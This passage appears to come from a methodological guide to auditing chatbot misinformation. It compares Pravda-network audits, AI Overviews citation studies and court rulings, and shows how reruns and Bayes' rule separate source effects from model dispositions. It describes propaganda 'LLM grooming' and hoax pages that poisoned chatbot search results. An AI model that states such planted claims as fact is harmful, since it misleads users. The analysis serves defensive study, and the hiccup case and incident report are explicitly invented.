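A claim that a chatbot mentions to refute it shouldn't count as repeated, and neither audit counts it that way. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation, but NewsGuard's published rules class the flagged claims as debunks. The two audits differ in the second row of the table, where NewsGuard's rule is stricter. That rule makes sense if readers tend to ignore caveats, but it produces a higher number.

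Another appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, has the data to estimate how much higher the rate would be. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim, 10 called it unverified and 10 described "conflicting reports". If all 20 counted as repeats, the rate would rise from 5% to about 10%. Some answers without a Pravda link may have had similar caveats, but it seems unlikely that coding alone explains the 28-point gap.

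The choice of chatbots could matter too. NewsGuard tested several that the second audit left out, including Perplexity and Meta AI, but nobody outside NewsGuard can check whether this made a difference because it didn't say how any individual chatbot performed.

By April, NewsGuard had also put its report online, with debunks of several of these claims next to the questions themselves. A chatbot that searched for the Truth Social story in late April could have found NewsGuard's explanation that it was false.

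### Deliberate seeding or a lack of good pages

NewsGuard blames "LLM grooming", in which propagandists publish falsehoods in bulk so that language models will pick them up in training or through search. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are topics with little reliable material. Their main evidence is that none of the 34 Pravda citations appeared in answers to the three well-covered questions.

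This evidence is thinner than 416 answers might suggest. Copilot produced 28 of the citations. It cited Pravda in all eight runs of three questions and in four runs of another, but never on the remaining nine. The other six citations were all from Grok-2, on the Azov question. So five questions out of 13 drew citations, each from a single chatbot. If those five had been a random selection, the chance that all three well-covered questions would escape is

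C(10, 5) / C(13, 5) = 252 / 1,287 ≈ 20%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from *n*. The researchers did find a statistically significant association between specific questions and Pravda citations, but eight runs of one question on one chatbot are much weaker evidence than eight different questions. The obscure questions also closely matched the Pravda stories, so a search engine might have returned those stories even if better pages existed.

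A bigger problem is that the data-void explanation is about the citations, and 17 of the 21 answers that supported false claims did not cite Pravda. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited the network. It might have read Pravda pages without citing them, found the claims on other sites, or produced them from its weights. Rumors of American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine were several years old by then and were presumably in the training data.

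Testing the chatbots with search turned off would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but the study didn't do so. The researchers inferred the role of search from which questions drew the citations. They thought hallucination was unlikely because the chatbots didn't make up web addresses and several chatbots supported the same false claims. Both observations would also fit models that had learned the claims in training.

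The two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist can fill a data void. Even NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, has blamed data voids, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, so it doesn't appear to be targeting voids. That is a reasonable point about its strategy, but a network that publishes on everything will fill some voids without targeting them. Chatbot answers can't show what the network intended, because there is no reason to expect a model to treat a false page differently depending on why someone wrote it.

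### NewsGuard's filters and the 2026 follow-ups

NewsGuard reported in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) that the top ten chatbots repeated Russian claims in 20% of answers to a new set of 30 prompts. Its own system, a commercial model with two added safeguards, repeated none of the claims. One safeguard kept unreliable publishers out of the sources, and the other recognized known false claims and added NewsGuard's debunk to the context.

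This test removed the source but also supplied debunks, so it can't show the effect of removing the source alone. The debunks might have been enough by themselves, because they gave the model the correct answer along with the question. NewsGuard also compared its system with other companies' chatbots, when it should have compared it with the same model without the safeguards. The 20% rate doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 33%, because the prompts were different. NewsGuard sells both of the datasets behind the safeguards, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

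In *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*, Sadeghi (2026) stands by the one-in-three figure. Sadeghi co-wrote the March 2025 audit and now works at Alethea, which sells tools for detecting disinformation. Sadeghi points out that three independent investigations documented the Pravda network, but describes only NewsGuard's as a test of chatbots. The article cites the other two, by the American Sunlight Project and the French agency Viginum, as evidence of the network's size and structure.

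More recent results are mixed. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard researchers to test chatbots on 30 questions about false claims from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. They found that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", but that the AI summaries in some search engines warranted more caution. A month earlier, Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported that researchers were still finding such citations in mainstream chatbots. Both findings can be true because a chatbot can often cite a propaganda site but seldom endorse its claims, as Copilot's record in 2025 shows.

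### News questions with search on and off

The February 2026 news study by Suzgun and colleagues offers a better way of separating search errors from model errors, although it covered ordinary news rather than propaganda. The six chatbots it tested got about 12% of answers wrong, and the researchers had three language models sort the 1,497 errors by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant or sufficient material | 38.8% |
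| Found a page on the subject with different details | 32.7% |
| Overrode the retrieved evidence | 8.2% |
| Misread a correct source | 3.3% |
| Other causes | 17.0% |

The first two rows are the retrieval failures, which together account for 71.5% of the errors. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots used the 10–12% figure from English-language pages. Someone who saw only the answer and the BBC article might think the model had invented the number.

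The errors in the third row most clearly reflect the model. They made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes and less than 10% of every other chatbot's. The sorting was fairly rough, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The researchers also warn that the sorting doesn't cleanly separate the model from the search pipeline.

With search turned off, error rates on questions from the BBC's US and Canada service rose by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 46 for Grok 4, which went from 0.8 mistakes a day to 12.2, out of 25 questions. In Hindi, GPT-5's gap was only 15 points, because search was less helpful. The effect of search therefore depends on what there is to find as well as on the chatbot. Search mostly removed errors about news, but it might add them for an obscure propaganda claim, and the same comparison would show this.

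Suzgun and colleagues also ran a test relevant to NewsGuard's leading prompts. They put a false premise in each of 100 questions by changing one detail, then gave the questions to four of the chatbots. One question attributed a figure on the progress of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, to the Heritage Foundation, when an article had attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. Accuracy fell from 88–96% on ordinary questions to 70% for Grok 4, 46% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 19% for GPT-5.

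Small changes to the questions raised GPT-5's error rate from 12% to 81%, a much larger difference than the one between the two Pravda audits. The altered questions were deliberately tricky and covered only four days of English-language news, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

The coding rule mattered here too, since Grok ranks above Claude if the audit counts correct answers but below it if the audit counts detected falsehoods. Claude detected the false premise in 78 of its 100 answers but chose the correct option in only 46, so at least 32 answers were wrong even though it had detected the premise. Grok detected 59 and got 70 right.

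### Whether AI Overviews match their cited pages

Some audits check whether an answer matches its sources rather than whether it is true. Xu and colleagues had a language model check the claims in Google's AI Overviews this way, using five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
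| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | 7.0% |

For example, one overview said that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, but the cited page said it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. That claim counts as "incorrect". The percentages for the last three labels add up to 11.0%, the study's figure for unsupported claims.

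Some of that 11% comes from how the researchers measured it. They couldn't collect pages from social networks, so a claim taken from a Facebook post would seem to be missing from its source. If every suspect claim in an overview that cited such a page was in fact supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Fewer than half of the claims in the climate category matched their sources, largely because weather forecasts had changed by the time the crawler saved the pages.

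A claim can also match its source and still be false. This kind of audit would have labeled the advice to eat one small rock a day "clear", because the cited page gave the same advice. It measures whether the system reports its sources faithfully, so it passes falsehoods copied from a source and may fail true statements that come from the model's weights.

The result also depends on who does the checking. Xu and colleagues found that 94.8% of health claims matched their sources. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, estimated that 56.7% of cited health statements did, with a 95% interval of 45–69%. Their study used longer and harder questions and a different checking program. That program was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate from 47.1% to 56.7%.

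Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against lists of points written by physicians. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the text, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. This may be because Gemini, the model behind the overviews, relies mainly on its weights and finds citations to fit, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell without comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

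### What to record for each answer

An audit that saves only a verdict and a list of links can't separate the source from the model afterwards. The auditor needs the same records for each answer as for a single incident, above all the search queries and the text that the chatbot received. Where the product hides these, the record should say so. An audit also needs:

- Whether the prompt was neutral, leading or malign. Rates for the three should be separate.
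- The full answer, with one code for how it treats the false claim (asserted, attributed, repeated with a caveat, debunked or not answered) and a separate code for whether it cites a suspect site. Other people can then apply their own definition of "repeated".
- Whether each retrieved page contains the claim, and whether it endorses or debunks it. A fact-check and a propaganda article may contain the same sentence.
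- The answers to the same prompt with search off.

With these records, an auditor can report how often the search returned a page endorsing the claim and how often the model repeated the claim after retrieving such a page. Suppose two chatbots each repeat a false claim in 10% of answers. The first retrieves a propaganda page in 10% of runs and repeats the claim every time, while the second retrieves one in every run and repeats the claim in 10% of them. A single overall rate would hide the fact that the first has a better search engine but a model much more likely to repeat false claims from the pages it retrieves.

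If a model repeats a claim as often without search as with it, blocking the Pravda sites probably won't help much. If the model has both learned the claim and retrieved it, the auditor needs value substitution to find out which version it used.

An auditor who can't rerun everything can take a random sample of prompts and run each several times with search on and several times with it off. Rerunning only the bad answers with search off would exaggerate the role of search, because some of them would disappear on a second attempt even with search on. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions without changing the search setting, one run of Gemini supported the false claim and the other didn't 17% of the time.

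## What a traced output shows about the model's dispositions

Once the reruns have established whether a piece of text caused an alarming answer, the investigator must decide what the answer shows about the model. The conclusion should state the conditions under which the answer appeared and claim only what the tests support.

### What each result supports

| Result of the tests | Disposition it supports | What it doesn't support |
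|---|---|---|
| Copied and asserted as fact | Credulity, a tendency to state such text as true when it is in the context | A tendency to invent the claim, or a wish to harm |
| Copied and attributed to its source | A tendency to pass on such material | Credulity, since the answer doesn't vouch for the claim |
| Copied because a user asked for it | Willingness to carry out that kind of request | Agreement with the words |
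| Triggered | A tendency to produce the content from the weights when a certain kind of text is present | The same behavior when no such text is present |
| Unprompted | A tendency to produce the content in answer to questions like the one tested | The same tendency on other subjects, or a lasting goal |

Copying satire as fact is evidence of credulity, but finding a wish to harm would take a different test. A credulous model should repeat harmless jokes about as often as dangerous ones. The investigator can put one joke of each kind, similar in length and style, into the frozen pages. If the model states the harmless joke as fact in 40 runs out of 50 and the dangerous one in 41, credulity explains both. If the counts are 5 and 41, something about the danger makes the output more likely, which would be much more worrying. A well-trained model should repeat the dangerous joke less often than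 the harmless one, because dangerous advice deserves more caution.

The public cases are consistent with a credulous model that repeats false claims from its sources, whether or not they are harmful. Google's AI Overviews repeated the dangerous joke about eating rocks, but they also repeated harmless made-up claims about hot dogs and hula hoops.

Triggered output is more serious than copying in one respect, because the harmful content is in the weights and other pages might bring it out. In the National University of Singapore's experiments, even pages that opposed a harmful request made some models more likely to comply. This suggests that those models' refusals weaken when the models are given text on the subject. It doesn't show that they would write a bomb threat for someone who only wanted workplace safety advice.

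Unprompted output is the best evidence of a tendency that doesn't depend on the suspected page. But the developer's instructions are usually present in every run, so the investigator should repeat the test without them before attributing the output to the weights. Even output that comes from the weights may repeat an honest mistake in the training text. For example, a model that always gives the wrong dose of a medicine may have learned the wrong number.

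### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how much the same answer should change an investigator's mind, depending on what was in the context. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the model gives dangerous advice unprompted:

*p*(*H* | answer) = *p*(*H*) × *p*(answer | *H*) / [*p*(*H*) × *p*(answer | *H*) + *p*(not *H*) × *p*(answer | not *H*)]

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the investigator starts out thinking that *H* has a 5% chance of being true. With no source in the context, a model with the tendency gives dangerous advice with probability 0.2, and a model without it does so with probability 0.002. After one dangerous answer, the probability of *H* is

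0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.002) = 0.0100 / 0.0119 ≈ 84%

Now suppose a joke page was in the context. Many models would repeat the joke whether or not they give dangerous advice unprompted, so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5:

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.030 / 0.505 ≈ 6%

The advice is equally dangerous whether or not the joke page is present. Without a source, a model with the tendency is 100 times more likely to give this advice than a model without it. With the joke page present, it is only 1.2 times more likely to do so, and the investigator learns almost nothing about whether the model has the tendency.

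However, the same answer is good evidence of credulity. Suppose that half of all models are credulous and repeat the joke with probability 0.9, while the rest repeat it with probability 0.11. The overall probability of the answer is still 0.505, but the chance that this model is credulous rises from 50% to 0.45 / 0.505, or about 89%.

The calculation assumes that the investigator chose the question before seeing the answer. A viral screenshot doesn't meet that assumption, because people share the strangest answers they get. If a product without the tendency answers a million questions of this kind, a rate of 0.2% still produces about 2,000 dangerous answers, and any of them could go viral. The 84% would therefore be far too high for a viral screenshot.

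Reruns are usually more informative than the original answer. In the invented hiccup case, the model never advised holding one's breath until fainting in 50 runs with search turned off. A model that gave this advice 20% of the time would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of never giving it in 50 runs, but a model that gave it 2% of the time would have a 36% chance. If the investigator initially thought there was a 5% chance that the model gave the advice 2% of the time, the reruns would lower that chance only to about 2%.

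### Blaming the model for what a source supplied

People may attribute a false answer to the model even when they can see its source. Abbas and colleagues asked three graduate students to judge whether each of 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B came from edited passages or from the model's memory. The students saw the question, the passages and the answer, but not the result of the value-substitution test.

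The students' majority judgment differed from the automatic result on 20 of the 116 labeled items. In 18 of those 20, the students attributed the answer to the model's memory when it had repeated the false value from the passage. The researchers attribute this to readers treating a plainly false answer as the model's own error, even when it reproduces the passage faithfully.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. In 15 of the 18 cases, the answer gave the passage's value but also objected to it, and the objection must have drawn on the model's weights. Crediting memory for these mixed answers isn't obviously wrong, so only three cases are straightforward. The sample was also small and covered a single model, and pairs of students agreed on only 75–81% of the items.

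In an earlier round, blind judgments conflicted with the automatic labels on 18 of 97 answers, and 15 of those conflicts arose because the researchers hadn't yet edited the passage titles. This is a reason to check both the reader and the test when they disagree about a source.

The hot-dog hoax is a clearer example of a wrong diagnosis. The chatbots picked up the story within a day and responded to a later edit of the page, which suggests they found it through live search rather than in their training data. Germain also told Scientific American that the systems were giving out information "from my website". Schneier nevertheless titled his post "Poisoning AI Training Data" and wrote that creating a website was all it took.

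The comments under Schneier's post contain more evidence. Less than four hours after he published it, a reader pasted in an answer from Grok that listed his blog among the places that had covered the hoax. xAI can't have retrained Grok on the post in that time. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, described a similar experiment of his own and attributed the result to retrieval rather than the model's weights.

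The label matters because a hoax in a model's weights behaves differently from one that comes through search. If this hoax had entered the weights, it could have appeared with search off and survived the deletion of Germain's page, and the companies might have had to retrain their models. A hoax from search results can disappear as soon as the page drops out of them. Schneier may have been using "training data" loosely, and a page that stays online could well end up in a later model's training data, but that isn't what happened within a day in February 2026.

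Grok 4 gave its surname as "Hitler," and xAI says the answer came from a web search. If that is right, reading the answer as a statement of allegiance would be the same kind of mistake.

### Excusing the model because someone found a source

Ending the investigation once a source turns up is just as wrong. The words came from the joke page, but the system could have attributed the claim, warned that it might be a joke or left it out. Presenting the claim as true was a choice made by the model or by the people who designed and trained it.

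Some answers about the hot-dog hoax included a warning that the story might be a joke, so repeating it without one wasn't the only possible response. Claude didn't repeat the story, though it may never have retrieved the page.

Abbas and colleagues provide a better comparison because they gave every model the same retrieved passages and inserted false values by the same method. Qwen2.5-14B questioned the source in 140 answers, Llama-3.1-8B in 5 and Qwen2.5-7B in 1. Even when the false date was only 2 to 5 years off, the 14B model objected 43 times and the 7B model twice.

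The researchers wrote their list of objecting phrases after reading the 14B model's answers, so the counts may favor that model. But a check that didn't use the list found a difference in the same direction. Both the true and the false value appeared in 58% of the 14B model's undecided answers, compared with 16% of the 7B model's. So how readily a model accepts a doubtful page depends partly on the model.

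People can also excuse a model too much when the source accounts for only part of its answer. If a page accuses one plumber of fraud and the chatbot accuses another plumber with a similar name, the description of the fraud may match the page word for word, but the wrong name didn't come from the page.

### Google's claim that AI Overviews don't hallucinate

After the rocks and glue answers, Google wrote that its overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate' or make things up" in the ways that other products based on language models might. It said it had built them to show only information that top web results support. It said their errors usually came from misreading a query, misreading a nuance of language on a web page, or lacking good information.

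This is a fair account of where the rocks and glue advice came from, but it is less convincing as a general claim. When Xu and colleagues checked AI Overviews in 2026, 11% of the claims lacked support in the cited pages. Some of those claims may have been true, and "generally" leaves room for exceptions, but even on the most generous assumption about pages the researchers couldn't collect, about 5.3% of claims, or one in 19, lacked support.

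In its list, Google also attributes some of the model's faults to the web. A model that "misinterprets a nuance" by taking a sarcastic comment as advice has failed at reading, which is one of the main things people use it for.

In the Scientific American interview, Germain argued that people are more likely to believe a claim in an AI answer than on a website because "it's the company speaking to you". Someone who opens a website where a man calls himself the world's greatest hot dog eater can see who is making the claim and discount it, but an AI answer hides who is making it. Germain had found health answers that drew on a fake study a company had put online. He also said that people seldom click the links.

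A fake study can do the same harm to a patient who relies on it whether the model invented it or found it. Google's distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but it is a poor defense against a complaint about harm. If anything, a company that promises to show only what the top results support becomes responsible for choosing those results well.

### Court rulings on whose statement it is

German courts have begun to decide whether an AI Overview is Google's own statement. On May 28, 2026, a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop linking two publishers to scams. In January, a search for one publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, had produced an overview that began with "Yes". It described dubious practices, subscription traps and frequent name changes, then advised customers on what to do.

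The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. Google had organized and assessed the search results in its own words, and some of the overview's claims didn't appear on any of the linked pages. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different company, and it didn't mention the publishers.

Google argued that customers had complained about the publishers online and that users could check the links. The court replied that being able to check a statement doesn't remove liability for it, and that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to open every link before relying on them.

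The damaging part of the overview was the connection to the publishers, which the court found in none of the sources. An investigator who compared the overview with the law firm's warning would probably have found many of the same accusations in both and concluded that the overview had copied them. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), an analysis by the law firm SKW Schwarz, describes additions like the connection to the publishers as hallucinations.

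Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case. Google's overviews had named cheaper "scent twins" of a company's perfumes and linked to the sellers. According to SKW Schwarz, the text largely matched the ordinary search results and each statement had a link. The court ruled that Google wasn't using the trademarks in its own advertising.

SKW Schwarz considers the two decisions compatible, while *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by another law firm, Grünecker, finds "markedly different views" of the search company's role. Both readings are defensible, since trademark law addresses a different question from the law on false accusations. However, copying may not protect a company, because the Munich court also relied on the overview's wording, structure and advice, and an overview could have all of these even if every claim in it came from a page.

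The Munich ruling isn't final. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google would appeal. Vetrugno (2026) remarks in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court's theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary.

The ruling also isn't evidence about the model's motives. This kind of liability doesn't require fault, and Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes the court's view that an AI's opinion is "the result of an algorithm" rather than anyone's conviction.

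American courts haven't settled the question. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after considering evidence about the warnings the user had seen. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let a conservative activist's defamation suit proceed in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google doesn't contend that its AI's accusations against Starbuck, which include sexual assault, are true. The judge took no position on whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can.

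In the Delaware case, Starbuck tries to infer a disposition directly from an output. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he got this from the chatbot. He also alleges that the AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google says the admission of bias followed manipulative inputs. Adams let both allegations stand because, at this stage, a claim only has to be possible.

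A chatbot normally has no access to its makers' motives or to other people's conversations, so its admissions are poor evidence about either. A better test of political bias would be to ask the same neutral questions about a few dozen public figures, half of them conservative, and compare how often the system makes false accusations against conservatives and against the others. If the rates are similar, the evidence for political bias is weak, even though the statements about Starbuck were false.

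### Matching the remedy to the cause

The formula for the live rate, *r* × *f* + (1 − *r*) × *g*, also helps in choosing a remedy. Source filters lower *r*, the share of runs in which the suspect page reaches the model. Better instructions or training can lower *f*, the rate of the bad output when the page is present. Retraining the model to remove the content from its weights lowers *g*, the rate without the page. The table applies each change to the invented hiccup case.

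| Change | *r* | *f* | *g* | Live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 76% |
| Filter out most appearances of the joke page | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Train the model to recognize the joke | 0.925 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Remove the advice from the weights | 0.925 | 0.82 | 0 | 76% |

Removing the advice from the weights would be expensive and achieve little, because almost all the bad answers depend on the page. The filter and the training look equally good on the live product, but running the model on a saved copy of the page would show the difference. After the filter, the model would still repeat the joke in 82% of runs with the page, so a similar joke on another site could cause the same problem. For example, Google's limits on satire didn't stop the hula-hoop hoax.

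Filters are quick, and they are the right fix when the model could not have recognized the joke. If the system cut off a satire label before the text reached the model, the system should keep the label. If an operator's instruction caused the output, the operator can change the instruction.

Filtering sources works poorly against output triggered by web pages, because those pages may look harmless. The developer can instead train the model to keep refusing when it is given relevant text, or check the finished answer before showing it. If the model produces the content without any page, blocking websites won't help.

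The Munich case calls for a different remedy, comparing the answer with its sources. The court thought Google could do this and noted that it hadn't, even after the publishers complained. Grünecker recommends that companies have a way to trace disputed answers to their sources. According to a translation of the judgment published by PPC Land (2026), later overviews warned users not to confuse one of the publishers with the "dubious" firm. That corrects the result of one search, but SKW Schwarz explains that the court thought similar claims could appear again.

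Automatic warnings about claims from the model's weights are not yet reliable enough for general use. Abbas and colleagues calculated that flagging such claims is worthwhile only if

share of flags that are correct > 1 / (1 + *c*)

where *c* is the cost of missing a claim divided by the cost of a false alarm. If the costs are equal, more than half the flags must be correct, and the best result was 45%. If a miss is three times as costly, as it might be for medical advice, the threshold falls to 25%. At that ratio flagging cut the total cost by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by less than 8% for each of the other five models.

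Training a model to distrust pages may also make it reject true news that conflicts with what it learned earlier. The developer should test the retrained model on surprising but accurate pages as well as on jokes.

### Wording for an incident report

An incident report should say what the system did, how often, under what conditions and with which text in the context. "The AI wants people to faint" claims far too much, and "the AI only repeated a website" leaves out the model's part in it. This version uses the invented hiccup case, with a few more invented details:

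On March 3, 2026, the chatbot told a user with hiccups to hold their breath until they fainted. The user gave us a share link, and we got the same advice in 38 of 50 new chats. The advice came from a joke post on a forum. It appeared in 41 of 50 runs when we gave the model saved copies of the pages it had originally retrieved, in 1 of 50 when we replaced the joke post with an ordinary health page, and in 0 of 50 with search off. The chatbot stated the advice as fact and did not mention the forum, although the text it received included two replies calling the post a joke. We conclude that the model tends to repeat this joke as medical advice when the post is in its context, even alongside those replies. It rarely gave the advice without the post, but 50 search-off runs can't rule out a rate of up to about 6%. The results are not evidence that the model aims to harm users, and we did not test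 other jokes or medical questions. We recommend that the company stop using this forum for medical answers, train the model to recognize replies that identify a post as a joke, and then repeat the test with the saved pages, because blocking the forum won't change how the model treats a similar joke from another source.
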